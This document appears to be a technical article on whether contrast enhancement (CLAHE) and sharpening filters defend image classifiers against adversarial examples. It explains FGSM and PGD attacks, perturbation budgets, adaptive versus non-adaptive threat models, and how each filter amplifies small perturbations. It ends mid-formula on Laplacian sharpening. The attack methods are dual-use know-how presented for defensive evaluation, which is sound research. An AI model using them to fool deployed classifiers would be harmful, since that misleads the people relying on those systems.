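# Contrast enhancement and sharpening as defences against adversarial examples in image classifiers

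## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of filtering the input

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "pneumonia". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return a wrong label. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation, and human viewers usually don't notice it.

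One defence that needs little computation is to pass every image through a standard enhancement filter before classifying it. The usual candidates are CLAHE (contrast limited adaptive histogram equalization), unsharp masking and high-frequency emphasis. CLAHE stretches contrast separately in each region of an image, up to a set limit. Unsharp masking sharpens an image by adding back a multiple of the difference between it and a blurred copy. High-frequency emphasis uses the Fourier transform to represent the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves, then amplifies the fine ones while keeping the coarse ones.

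### From a gradient to a perturbation

Classifiers are trained using a loss function, whose value is high when the network's output fits the correct label badly. Training calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. The same calculation also gives the loss's response to a small change in each pixel. These responses form the gradient with respect to the pixels, which is positive where brightening a pixel would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

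The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient with respect to the pixels. The budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Because the formula keeps only the sign of the gradient, it changes a pixel by the full ε whether that pixel affects the loss strongly or only slightly.

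If a pixel has brightness 120 on the 0–255 scale of an 8-bit image and the budget is 8, FGSM changes it to 128 when the gradient there is positive and to 112 when it is negative. A pixel that started at 250 would rise to 258 with a positive gradient, which is above the maximum, so implementations clip it to 255. *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks* (Chang, He and Li, 2018) gives the allowed range for a pixel on a 0–1 scale as max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε).

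Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why changes this small can overturn a confident label. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, a perturbation that follows the sign of every weight shifts the total by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With weights of size 0.01 and a budget ε of eight grey levels (0.031 on a 0–1 scale), the shift is about 47. Random noise of the same size per pixel would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.12. The damage therefore comes from thousands of tiny changes that all shift the total in the same direction, and a filter that disrupted this pattern could in principle undo much of it. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the attack to work. On MNIST,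 a collection of handwritten digits, the attack gave one of their networks an error rate of 89.4% at a budget of 0.25.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, lightly simplified, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

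where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which takes any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the edge of the permitted range. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and it recomputes the gradient after every step.

With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, the pixel at 120 from the earlier example can range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 127, a positive gradient moves it to 129 and the projection returns it to 128. By the next step all the other pixels have moved too, so the gradient at this one may have turned negative, which would lower the pixel to 126.

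Those corrections make PGD the harder test. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. One of their networks, trained to resist attack, labelled 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD with the same budget. They also found that networks trained only on FGSM examples with a large budget had no resistance to PGD. FGSM alone is therefore a fairly weak test of a defence.

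### Budgets and their units

Papers usually write the budget as a limit on the ℓ∞ norm, which just means the largest change to any single pixel value. The number itself is meaningless without the scale of the pixels. One grey level is one step on the 0–255 scale, and the conversion is

grey levels = 255 × ε ÷ (width of the pixel range)

On a 0–1 scale, 8/255 (about 0.031) is eight grey levels, and 0.001 is about a quarter of one. Mądry and colleagues give the budget for their colour photographs in grey levels, as "ε = 8". The current defaults in the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) use the same budget, written as 0.031, with a step size of 0.007 (about 2/255) and 100 iterations.

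The same perturbation budget can mean different changes in grey level, depending on how pixels are scaled. The 0.007 in *Auto-ART* equals two grey levels, but the ε of .007 in the best-known illustration in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper equals one, because the network under attack first converts its pixels to a different scale. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) scales pixels from −1 to 1, so its smallest budget of 0.001 is only about an eighth of a grey level. FGSM still fooled all three of its networks on more than 90% of images at that budget. But an attacker who has to deliver an ordinary 8-bit file cannot make such a small change, because rounding restores the original pixels exactly if they were whole grey levels. A comparison of two defences should therefore start by converting both budgets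 to grey levels.

### Counting what the classifier gets right

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong. Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack and budget. A stronger attack can only lower it, so any measured figure is an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attacker.

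Papers define attack success rate differently, so the same experiment can produce different figures. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly. An attacker perturbs all 100, and the classifier now labels 30 correctly, all of them among the original 90. Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 30% and the attack success rate is 70%, but 10 of the 70 mislabelled images were already mislabelled before the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that some papers exclude such images, which here would give 60 out of 90, or 67%. Other papers, including *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), count every prediction that changes. If the attack changed four of the ten original errors to a different wrong label, the rate would be 64%.

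With a filter in front of it, the classifier might label 85 clean images correctly and 50 attacked ones, including the 30 it had right before. Robust accuracy would rise from 30% to 50%, and clean accuracy would fall by five points. A paper could also report that the filter corrected 20 of the 70 images that were wrong under attack, or 29%. Mukta and colleagues' "defense success rate" appears to be a figure of this kind. Their best result, 52.23% for ResNet50, matches 246 of the 471 images on which the attack had fooled the network, but it doesn't match any whole number out of the 500 test images. Their test set contains only images that every network labelled correctly beforehand, so clean accuracy without a filter is 100% by construction.

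### What the attacker knows

With a filter in place, the label is the output of classifier(filter(image)). An attacker may know both parts, the classifier alone, or neither. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) calls attacks in these three cases white-box, grey-box and black-box.

| Attacker knows | How the attacker finds a perturbation | Type of attack |
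|---|---|---|
| Classifier and filter | From the two together, as one system | Adaptive |
| Classifier only | From the classifier's gradient, as if no filter existed | Non-adaptive |
| Neither | From a substitute model, or by querying the system | Transfer attack, if from a substitute |

A transfer attack works because a perturbation computed on one model often fools another, though less reliably. Mądry and colleagues' network for colour photographs correctly classified 50.0% of images under seven-step PGD computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy.

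Not all authors use "white-box" as Machado and colleagues do. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines a white-box attacker as someone who knows the network's architecture and parameters, and leaves out preprocessing. Chang and colleagues define the term the same way. The US standards agency's general definition (NIST, 2025) covers the whole machine-learning system and includes attackers who know about its defences, but the same document's passage on white-box evasion attacks mentions only the model's architecture and parameters.

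A researcher can compute perturbations on the bare classifier with full access to its weights, switch the filter on afterwards, and still call the attack white-box under common usage. Mukta and colleagues run this experiment and describe their attack as white-box but non-adaptive, while less careful papers omit "non-adaptive".

The omission matters because the attack raises the loss of classifier(image), while the system computes classifier(filter(image)). Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, point out that PGD needs gradients through the whole pipeline, including the transformations. If the attack does worse once the filter is on, a non-adaptive test cannot show why. The filter may have destroyed something that any attacker would need. Or the perturbation may have been less effective only because it was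 computed for the classifier alone, in which case an attacker can repair it by including the filter in the calculation.

Filtering the input can still greatly reduce an attack's success rate. In *MissClick* (2026), an attack on models that decide where to click on a screenshot, JPEG compression or a light blur cut the success rate against one model from 75.07% to below 21%. As the paper notes, this does not establish robustness to an attack optimised through the preprocessing.

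Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, provided it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fixed filter setting looks like a poor secret by that standard, because the filters come from public libraries with a handful of customary settings, which an attacker could try one by one.

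### Why filters attract users

Filtering is a reasonable defence to try because a perturbation is a finely tuned pattern that ordinary image processing can disrupt. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), a study of attacks under realistic conditions, notes that routine preprocessing, especially image compression, can significantly weaken adversarial examples.

Filters also add little computing time. Mukta and colleagues timed blurring at 0.15 milliseconds per image and JPEG compression at 0.74, against 390 milliseconds or more for the classifier on an ordinary processor. They did not time the enhancement filters, but unsharp masking is mostly a blur followed by some arithmetic, so it should take about as long. Filtering also requires no change to the classifier, which helps people who bought theirs from a vendor and cannot retrain it. In medical imaging, the filter may already be in use, because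 CLAHE is a familiar way to bring out faint structure in low-contrast scans. Researchers have tried enhancement as a defence on chest X-rays.

The main alternative asks for much more. Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked images so that it learns to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical by mixing FGSM examples into the training data, which brought the error rate on attacked digits down from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving it at 86.2%. Mądry and colleagues put the aim in general form:

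min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part uses PGD to search for the worst perturbation δ within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that perturbation. Running an attack inside every training step takes a lot of computation, and the resulting classifier usually loses some clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the robust models averaged 7.59 points lower in clean accuracy. The best of them reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against a standard set of four attacks with a budget of 8/255.

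Filtering the input avoids retraining the classifier, but it too can lower accuracy on clean images, because the filtered images differ from those the classifier was trained on. When Mukta and colleagues reduced the number of brightness levels to 16, one network that had not been retrained correctly classified only 57.0% of the clean images, all of which it had classified correctly before filtering.

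Researchers first tried filters that discard fine variation, hoping to discard the perturbation with it. They used blurring, median filtering, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. CLAHE, unsharp masking and high-frequency emphasis instead strengthen faint detail, so they can enlarge the perturbation as well.

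## Setting up CLAHE and what it does to a small perturbation

CLAHE builds on histogram equalization, an older way of raising contrast. An image's histogram records how many pixels it has at each grey level. Equalization ranks the pixels by brightness and gives each a new brightness in proportion to its rank, so the darkest go to the bottom of the scale, the middle-ranked to the middle and the brightest to the top. Adaptive equalization ranks each pixel only against its surroundings, which brings out detail in parts of the image that are darker or lighter than the rest. Three researchers invented it independently between 1976 and 1981, according to *Adaptive Histogram Equalization And Its Variations* (Pizer, Amburn and colleagues, 1986).

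Ranking works badly in flat areas. In a patch of clear sky the pixels differ by only a few grey levels, mostly because of sensor noise, and equalization stretches those few levels over much of the scale. Clinicians found the magnified noise very disturbing, so Pizer and colleagues (1987) limited the stretching. Karel Zuiderveld, a co-author, published a version for programmers in *Graphics Gems IV* (1994), which the documentation for MATLAB's CLAHE function, *adapthisteq*, cites. An adversarial perturbation is also a variation of a few grey levels, and the algorithm cannot distinguish it from noise or faint detail.

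### From tiles to a brightness map

OpenCV is an open-source image library with a widely used version of CLAHE. An older copy of its code, in Mbed's *gr-peach-opencv-project*, processes an 8-bit image in this order:

1. It divides the image into a grid of equal tiles. If the sides don't divide evenly, it first extends the image by mirroring the border.
2. For each tile, it counts the pixels at each of the 256 grey levels. Each count is one bin of the tile's histogram.
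3. It cuts any bin above a cap down to that cap and adds up the pixels it has cut off.
4. It shares this excess equally among all 256 bins, including the ones it has just cut.
5. It adds up the bins from dark to light. The running total at each grey level, multiplied by 255 and divided by the number of pixels in the tile, is the output brightness for that level. The 256 results are the tile's brightness map.
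6. It looks up each pixel's brightness in the maps of the four nearest tiles and averages the four answers, giving more weight to the tiles whose centres are closer. It then rounds the average to a whole grey level.

The averaging in the last step hides the borders between tiles. Only two maps are available near the edge of the image, and only one in the corners.

Pizer and colleagues also tried giving the excess only to bins below the cap, in proportion to the counts they already held. They dropped this method because moving a single pixel into a previously empty bin could strongly change brightness throughout the image. Equal sharing avoids this problem, which is useful in a filter meant to withstand small changes.

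### How much a small change grows

Write h(i) for the number of pixels in bin i after clipping and sharing, and N for the number of pixels in the tile. The brightness map is

m(i) = (255 ÷ N) × [ h(0) + h(1) + … + h(i) ]

Going up one grey level adds one more bin to the sum, so

m(i) − m(i − 1) = 255 × h(i) ÷ N

The right-hand side is the slope of the map at level i, which is also the gain on a small perturbation. If an attack raises a pixel from level i − 1 to level i, the pixel's output value rises by that amount. A slope of 1 leaves contrast unchanged. Because the slope is proportional to the height of the bin, capping the bins also limits the gain. To keep the slope at or below S, Pizer and colleagues set the cap at S times the average bin height. Most people now call S the clip limit.

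*S-E Pipeline* (Neha, Chaturvedi and Shafique, 2024) used CLAHE to defend chest X-ray classifiers, with a clip limit of 8 and tiles "of size 4*4". If that means a 4 × 4 grid, each tile of a 224 × 224 image has 56 × 56 = 3,136 pixels, an average of 12.25 for each of the 256 histogram bins. A clip limit of 8 caps a bin at 98 pixels. The gain at a capped bin is 255 × 98 ÷ 3,136 = 7.97, so a change of one grey level becomes about eight. With a clip limit of 2, the cap would be 24.5 pixels, which the OpenCV code rounds down to 24, and the gain is 1.95.

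The shared-out excess raises these figures a little. Take a tile that is mostly smooth background, with 140 pixels at each of 20 neighbouring grey levels and the other 336 pixels spread thinly, three to a level, over 112 more. The remaining 124 levels are empty. Following the OpenCV steps gives these gains on a change of one grey level:

| Pixels at the grey level | No clipping | Clip limit 8 | Clip limit 2 |
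|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

With a clip limit of 2, the steepest gain is 2.7, because each bin over the limit keeps 24 pixels and then receives nine of the clipped pixels. This share can never exceed the average number of pixels per bin, so in OpenCV the gain can exceed the clip limit by at most about 1. Pizer and colleagues' method avoids this overshoot by searching for a lower cap, so that the redistributed pixels only bring the bins back up to the limit. In this tile, at a clip limit of 8, the cap is about 94 pixels and the limit is 98.

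CLAHE therefore amplifies a perturbation at crowded grey levels and compresses it at sparse ones. The amplification outweighs the compression because most pixels sit at the crowded levels, where the map is steep. The gains at the 256 levels average almost exactly 1, since the map runs from one end of the scale to the other, but the gain averaged over this tile's pixels is 7.4 with a clip limit of 8 and 2.5 with a clip limit of 2. As long as the map stays fixed, no clip limit can bring the pixel average noticeably below 1, so CLAHE can't be expected to shrink a perturbation across the whole image.

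Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) use the amplification in *Adversarial Examples Detection with Enhanced Image Difference Features*, equalizing images locally so that a detector can find the perturbation more easily. They reason that neighbouring pixels in a natural texture vary together, whereas a perturbation looks random from one pixel to the next.

A larger perturbation doesn't necessarily cause more wrong labels, because CLAHE also amplifies the image's own faint detail by the same factor. Pizer and colleagues cite tests in which people found simple patterns just as well when noise and signal grew together. Whether a neural network does equally well probably depends on whether it was trained on enhanced images.

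### What could still weaken the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, in which thousands of tiny changes all push the total the same way, suggests that a fixed brightness map would give little protection. The map never slopes downwards, so a pixel brightened by the attack never comes out darker than it would have without the attack, and each change still pushes the total the way the attacker wanted. If CLAHE helps, it must disrupt these aligned changes in some other way.

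One candidate is that CLAHE builds its map from the image it receives, so an attacked image, which has a different histogram, gets a different map. If the crowded band of the example tile lies at levels 118 to 137, with thinly filled levels on both sides, and FGSM moves half the pixels up by eight grey levels and half down, the band widens to levels 110 to 145. Most of its bins then hold about 70 pixels instead of 140, which makes the map through the band less steep. The attack's equal shifts of plus and minus eight become very unequal after CLAHE. With a clip limit of 8, a pixel at level 137 comes out about 30 levels brighter than it would have without the attack if the attack raises it by eight, and about 65 levels darker if the attack lowers it by eight.

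The flatter histogram leaves less clipped excess to redistribute, so the map rises more slowly across the sparse levels at the dark end of the scale. A pixel that the attack brightens from 80 to 88 comes out more than ten levels darker than it would have without the attack. The attacker did not plan this darkening. However, it affects all the dark pixels in the tile in much the same way, and a classifier may tolerate an overall shift in tone better than a fine pattern.

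CLAHE also changes the classifier's gradient. Because a deep network is nonlinear, its gradient on an equalized image can differ in sign at many pixels from its gradient on the original. A perturbation that would have raised the loss on the original image may therefore lower it on the filtered one. How often this happens depends on the network and has to be measured experimentally. This effect protects only against an attacker who computes the perturbation without accounting for the filter. Libraries such as Kornia include a differentiable option for CLAHE, which makes it easier for an attacker to account for it.

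Rounding is the other possible source of protection. At a gain of 0.49, a change of one grey level disappears about half the time because both levels round to the same output. But only 336 of the example tile's 3,136 pixels (11%) are at levels with this gain. With a clip limit of 2, the gain there is 0.98 and few levels merge. In the crowded band, CLAHE moves neighbouring levels further apart. Earlier defences deliberately merged levels across the whole image, and *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (2020) reports that attackers broke them by computing gradients as if rounding left pixels unchanged.

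### Choosing the grid and the clip limit

Pizer and colleagues give the most specific advice on tile size. Each output pixel blends the maps of four tiles, so the region that influences it has four times the area of one tile. For a wide range of medical images, they found that this region should cover between 1/16 and 1/64 of the picture, with the smaller size only for quite small features. That corresponds to a grid between 8 × 8 and 16 × 16. Much smaller regions made the result too sensitive to noise and could produce artefacts. A 4 × 4 grid is coarser than they recommend, since a quarter of the image then influences each pixel. However, they were choosing for human viewers. MathWorks advises finding the number of tiles by experiment.

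The number of tiles is easily confused with their size. OpenCV's *Histograms* tutorial says that "tileSize" is 8x8 by default, but OpenCV's reference page, *Class cv::CLAHE*, defines the setting as the number of tiles in each row and column. The confusion has probably spread to published papers. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) reports "8×8 pixel tiles" with a clip limit of 2.0, and Neha and colleagues' wording could also mean either the number of tiles or their size. A tile that literally measured 4 × 4 pixels would have only 16 pixels to spread over 256 bins, far too few for a useful histogram.

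The same problem arises by accident with small images. CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 × 32 pixels, so the default 8 × 8 grid divides them into tiles of 4 × 4 pixels. A clip limit of 2 should then cap each histogram bin at an eighth of a pixel, but OpenCV raises any cap below one to one whole pixel. With 16 pixels per tile, that gives a gain of 255 ÷ 16, or about 16. Every clip limit below 32 has the same effect, so limits of 2, 4 and 8 produce identical results on these images. A 2 × 2 grid avoids the problem because each tile has 256 pixels, which makes the cap in pixels equal to the clip limit.

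In *CLAHE is not consistent with variable image size*, a report on OpenCV's bug tracker, Pepper (2013) complained that the same settings act differently on images of different sizes. Pepper later withdrew it as a bug, arguing that CLAHE has no real specification to violate. The maximum possible gain hardly changes with image size, because the tile's area cancels out of the calculation, except when tiles are so small that rounding the cap matters. But smaller tiles have patchier histograms, so the gain varies more erratically from one level to the next. Settings tuned on full-size scans should therefore be checked again if the scans will be shrunk before filtering.

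OpenCV's default clip limit of 40 allows a gain of about 40. It clips a bin only when more than 15.6% of the tile's pixels share one grey level, so it may never clip anything in a varied scene. Settings for classifiers are usually much lower, such as the 2.0 in the brain tumour study. The *CLAHE* reference page for Albumentations, a library for altering training images, gives a default range of 1 to 4.

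A clip limit that is too high produces grain in areas that should be smooth, such as sky, skin or the dark margin of an X-ray. López de la Rosa, Gómez-Sirvent and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Centric or Data-Centric Approach*, use CLAHE on photographs of hot-rolled steel because adaptive equalization without a limit can greatly increase the noise. Visible rectangles mean that the software isn't blending neighbouring maps, and too fine a grid can make a picture look unnatural even with blending. If the output looks just like the input, the clip limit is probably near the bottom of its scale or on the wrong scale.

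CLAHE's gain is hard to judge by eye but simple to measure. One way is to raise a random half of the pixels in a clean 8-bit image by one grey level, filter the original and altered images, and subtract one result from the other. The average size of the difference at the altered pixels shows how strongly the chosen settings amplify the smallest change an 8-bit file can hold. The classifier's accuracy on clean filtered images also needs checking, because a network trained without CLAHE can lose accuracy when it is added later.

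### Brightness alone or every colour channel

OpenCV's function takes one channel at a time. Running it separately on the red, green and blue channels of a colour image gives each channel its own map, so the same perturbation might grow eightfold in red and shrink by half in green. The image's colours also shift. Most libraries avoid this by processing only brightness. MathWorks' colour example and Albumentations both convert to LAB, a colour space with one lightness channel (L) and two colour channels, apply CLAHE to L and convert back. scikit-image, a Python library, converts to HSV and processes the value channel, which is the largest of the red, green and blue values.

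The choice affects how much of the perturbation the filter changes. FGSM picks a sign for each colour channel separately. If it raises red and blue by eight grey levels and lowers green by eight, brightness falls by only about 1.4, with the usual weights of 0.30 for red, 0.59 for green and 0.11 for blue. Most of that change is in colour, so CLAHE on the L channel neither amplifies nor reduces it much. In HSV, by contrast, doubling the value channel doubles red, green and blue, along with any differences between them. Processing brightness alone is the better default because it keeps the picture's colours recognisable to the classifier, but it leaves much of a colour perturbation untouched.

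### Clip limits and pixel formats in different libraries

| Library | Clip limit | Tile setting | Pixel format |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Multiple of the average bin; default 40 | Number of tiles | 8-bit or 16-bit whole numbers, one channel |
| scikit-image | 0 to 1; default 0.01 | Size in pixels; default 1/8 of each side | Returns floating-point numbers |
| MathWorks | 0 to 1 | Number of tiles, at least 2 each way | Whole or floating-point numbers, greyscale |
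| Albumentations | At least 1; default range 1 to 4 | Number of tiles | 8-bit whole numbers or 32-bit floating point |

The same clip limit can have different effects in different libraries. In scikit-image, the limit is a fraction of the tile's pixels, so 0.01 caps each bin at 31 of the 3,136 pixels in the earlier example, for a gain of about 2.5. A limit of 8 in OpenCV is equivalent to 8 ÷ 256, or 0.031, in scikit-image. Entering 8 in scikit-image would turn clipping off. In OpenCV, 0.01 caps every bin at a single pixel. Nearly all the pixels are then excess, and sharing them equally among the bins makes the map almost a straight line, so the image hardly changes. MathWorks also uses a scale from 0 to 1, but its documentation doesn't give the formula behind it, so measuring the gain is safer than converting the number.

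Albumentations is designed to vary training images, so by default it applies CLAHE to each image with probability 0.5 and draws the clip limit at random from a range. A defence that isn't meant to be random needs a probability of 1 and a fixed clip limit.

Pixel formats can affect a test of the defence even more than the clip limit does. Attack software usually works on floating-point pixels between 0 and 1, but OpenCV's CLAHE accepts only whole numbers, so a researcher has to convert the attacked image first, typically to 8 bits. If the attack changes each pixel by at most 0.001, rounding to the nearest level removes the perturbation before CLAHE starts. If the code drops the fraction instead, as many programming languages do by default, a pixel that the attack lowered from 120 to 119.75 becomes 119, which makes the change four times as large, while a pixel raised to 120.25 goes back to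 120.

Very small changes can also vanish in software that accepts floating-point images. The scikit-image code, for example, sorts pixels into about 250 levels across the image's own brightness range before it builds the maps. A control experiment can separate this effect from that of CLAHE by measuring robust accuracy on attacked images that have been converted to 8 bits and back without the filter. Only the improvement beyond that baseline is due to CLAHE.

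## Setting up unsharp masking and high-frequency emphasis

How strongly CLAHE amplifies a perturbation depends on how many pixels share a grey level, whereas the two sharpening filters amplify it by an amount that depends on spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the image.

### Spatial frequency

If an image has alternating light and dark vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, the pattern repeats every two pixels, so its spatial frequency is 1/2 cycle per pixel. Stripes 16 pixels wide repeat every 32 pixels and have a frequency of 1/32 cycle per pixel. A checkerboard of single pixels alternates both across and down, which makes it the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold. A uniform area has a frequency of zero.

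The Fourier transform splits an image into waves, which are smooth versions of these patterns, each with its own frequency, direction and strength. Broad differences, such as a dark lung against a lighter background, are made up mostly of low-frequency waves. Sensor noise, fine texture and sharp edges need high-frequency waves, as does a perturbation whose sign keeps changing from pixel to pixel.

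A blur that takes weighted averages multiplies each wave in an image by a fixed factor, called the gain at that wave's frequency. The gains at all frequencies make up the filter's frequency response. A tutorial from San Diego State University demonstrates this with stripes that narrow from left to right. A blur 10 pixels wide barely changes the broad stripes and almost erases the fine ones.

### Unsharp masking

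Unsharp masking turns an image x into a sharpened image y:

y = x + a · (x − blur(x))

The multiplier a is the amount. The blur is usually Gaussian, meaning that each pixel becomes an average of its surroundings, with weights that fall off along a bell curve. The standard deviation σ of that curve, in pixels, sets the width of the blur and is usually what software means by the radius. A Gaussian blur multiplies a wave of frequency f by exp(−2π²σ²f²), so the gain of the whole filter is

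G(f) = 1 + a · (1 − exp(−2π²σ²f²))

For a uniform area the exponential equals 1 and so does the gain. For very fine detail the exponential practically vanishes and the gain approaches 1 + a. The amount therefore sets the highest gain, and the radius sets how fine a pattern must be to receive it. A pattern gets half the full boost when it repeats about every 5.3σ pixels. For smoothly shaded stripes the formula gives these gains:

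| Width of each stripe | σ = 1, a = 4 | σ = 2, a = 1 | σ = 5, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 5.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 pixels | 3.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 pixels | 2.1 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 8 pixels | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 16 pixels | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 32 pixels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The first two settings have almost the same effect on broad stripes because the boost at low frequencies is proportional to aσ². According to San Diego State University's tutorial, doubling the radius has the same effect at these frequencies as quadrupling the amount. But on one-pixel stripes, one setting multiplies contrast by five and the other by two. Someone who tunes the filter by looking at large structures could easily miss this difference, which matters because a perturbation is mostly fine detail.

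Suppose an attack adds a checkerboard of plus and minus one grey level to a flat area at level 120, so its pixels alternate between 121 and 119. A wide blur averages them to about 120. Sharpening with an amount of 4 turns the brighter pixels into 121 + 4 × 1 = 125 and the darker ones into 119 − 4 × 1 = 115, which increases the perturbation from ±1 to ±5. With a budget of eight grey levels, it would grow to about ±40. If the attack instead raises every pixel by one, the blurred copy also rises by one, so the difference between the image and the blurred copy stays at zero and the output rises by only one.

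Sharpening also keeps the direction of an FGSM change. The blurred change is a weighted average, so at a budget of eight levels it cannot exceed +8, and a pixel raised by eight still rises by at least eight after sharpening. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, that only strengthens the attack. Any protection has to come from clipping at black and white or, as with CLAHE, from a change in the classifier's gradient. PGD can leave some pixel changes well inside the budget, and sharpening may reverse these. With a sharpening amount of 4, a pixel raised by one among neighbours raised by an average of six changes by 1 + 4 × (1 − 6) = −19, so it ends up 19 levels darker.

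Colour images are simpler to sharpen than to process with CLAHE. Sharpening the red, green and blue channels separately preserves the colour of flat areas, because the gain there is 1 in every channel. However, it amplifies fine colour differences, including those in the perturbation. Sharpening only a lightness channel avoids amplifying most of these differences.

### Choosing the radius and the amount

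Radius settings don't always transfer between programs. scikit-image's *Unsharp masking* example and *Sharpen (Unsharp Mask)*, a documentation page for the open-source image-processing library GEGL, both use σ for the radius. But in the older version of the photo editor GIMP that the San Diego tutorial used, a sharpening radius of 2 or 3 matched a setting of 10 in GIMP's blur tool.

Recommended amounts are mostly low. The University of Edinburgh's *Unsharp Filter*, a reference page for students, gives 0.2 to 0.7 as a reasonable range, and GEGL's default is 0.5 with a radius of 3. Both settings are meant for human viewers. The chest X-ray study by Neha and colleagues used much higher settings, with amounts of 2 to 4 and radii of 5 to 7, for a maximum gain of 3 to 5.

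Unsharp masking can have almost no effect if the radius is very small. The example code from Albumentations draws σ from 0.1 to 0.5 and the amount from 0.2 to 0.7. At σ = 0.1 the neighbouring pixels get practically no weight, so the blurred copy is almost identical to the original and the difference between them is close to zero. Even at the top of both ranges, the gain on one-pixel stripes is only about 1.3.

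A flat grey square with a ±1 checkerboard added is a quick test of any implementation. If the checkerboard becomes ±(1 + a) after sharpening, the radius and amount are working as the formula predicts. If it stays at ±1, the radius is too small or a threshold setting is suppressing the effect.

### Median, maximum and minimum filters in place of the blur

The formula works with any smoothed copy, and Neha and colleagues also tried three filters that do not average pixels. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. Maximum and minimum filters use the brightest and darkest values in the window instead.

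The row of pixels below contains a speck four levels high, which could be part of a perturbation, and a real edge 40 levels high. The other rows show the output of unsharp masking with an amount of 2 and a window of three pixels. The averaging blur gives the centre pixel half the weight and each neighbour a quarter.

| Smoothed copy | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| None (the input) | 100, 100, 104, 100, 100, 140, 140, 140 |
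| Weighted average | 100, 98, 108, 98, 80, 160, 140, 140 |
| Median | 100, 100, 112, 100, 100, 140, 140, 140 |
| Maximum | 100, 92, 104, 92, 20, 140, 140, 140 |
| Minimum | 100, 100, 112, 100, 100, 220, 140, 140 |

Unsharp masking with an averaging blur sharpens both the speck and the edge. With a median filter, it triples the speck's contrast and leaves the edge unchanged, because the filter removes isolated specks but preserves clean edges. This looks like the opposite of what a defence needs. With a maximum filter, it can only darken pixels that are near brighter ones, while with a minimum filter it can only brighten pixels that are near darker ones.

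None of the three is linear. With a linear filter, reversing a perturbation reverses its effect. The maximum version leaves the bright speck unchanged and lowers both neighbours by eight levels, but if the speck were four levels darker than its surroundings, it would lower the speck by 12 levels and leave the neighbours unchanged.

These filters have no single frequency response either, because the gain on a pattern depends on the image underneath it. With an amount of 4 and a 3 × 3 median, vertical one-pixel stripes of ±1 on a flat area grow to ±9. Six of the nine pixels in each window belong to the opposite stripes, so the median always has the opposite sign. On a slope that brightens by ten levels per column, the same stripes are too weak to change the order of the columns, so the median equals the pixel itself and the stripes stay at ±1. Only a uniform shift in brightness has a fixed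 gain, and all three versions pass it unchanged.

The maximum filter has a more predictable effect on a perturbation of scattered +1s and −1s in a flat area. Nearly every 3 × 3 window contains at least one raised pixel, so the maximum is +1 almost everywhere. With an amount of 4, raised pixels stay at +1 and lowered ones fall to −1 − 4 × 2 = −9. The contrast grows fivefold, as with a wide Gaussian blur, but the area also darkens by an average of four levels. The minimum filter brightens it by an average of four levels. Neha and colleagues don't give a window size for these variants, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose one.

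### Laplacian sharpening

A cheaper filter looks only at a pixel's eight immediate neighbours. Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, where they sharpen images before any attack takes place, write it as

y = x + α · (K ∗ x)

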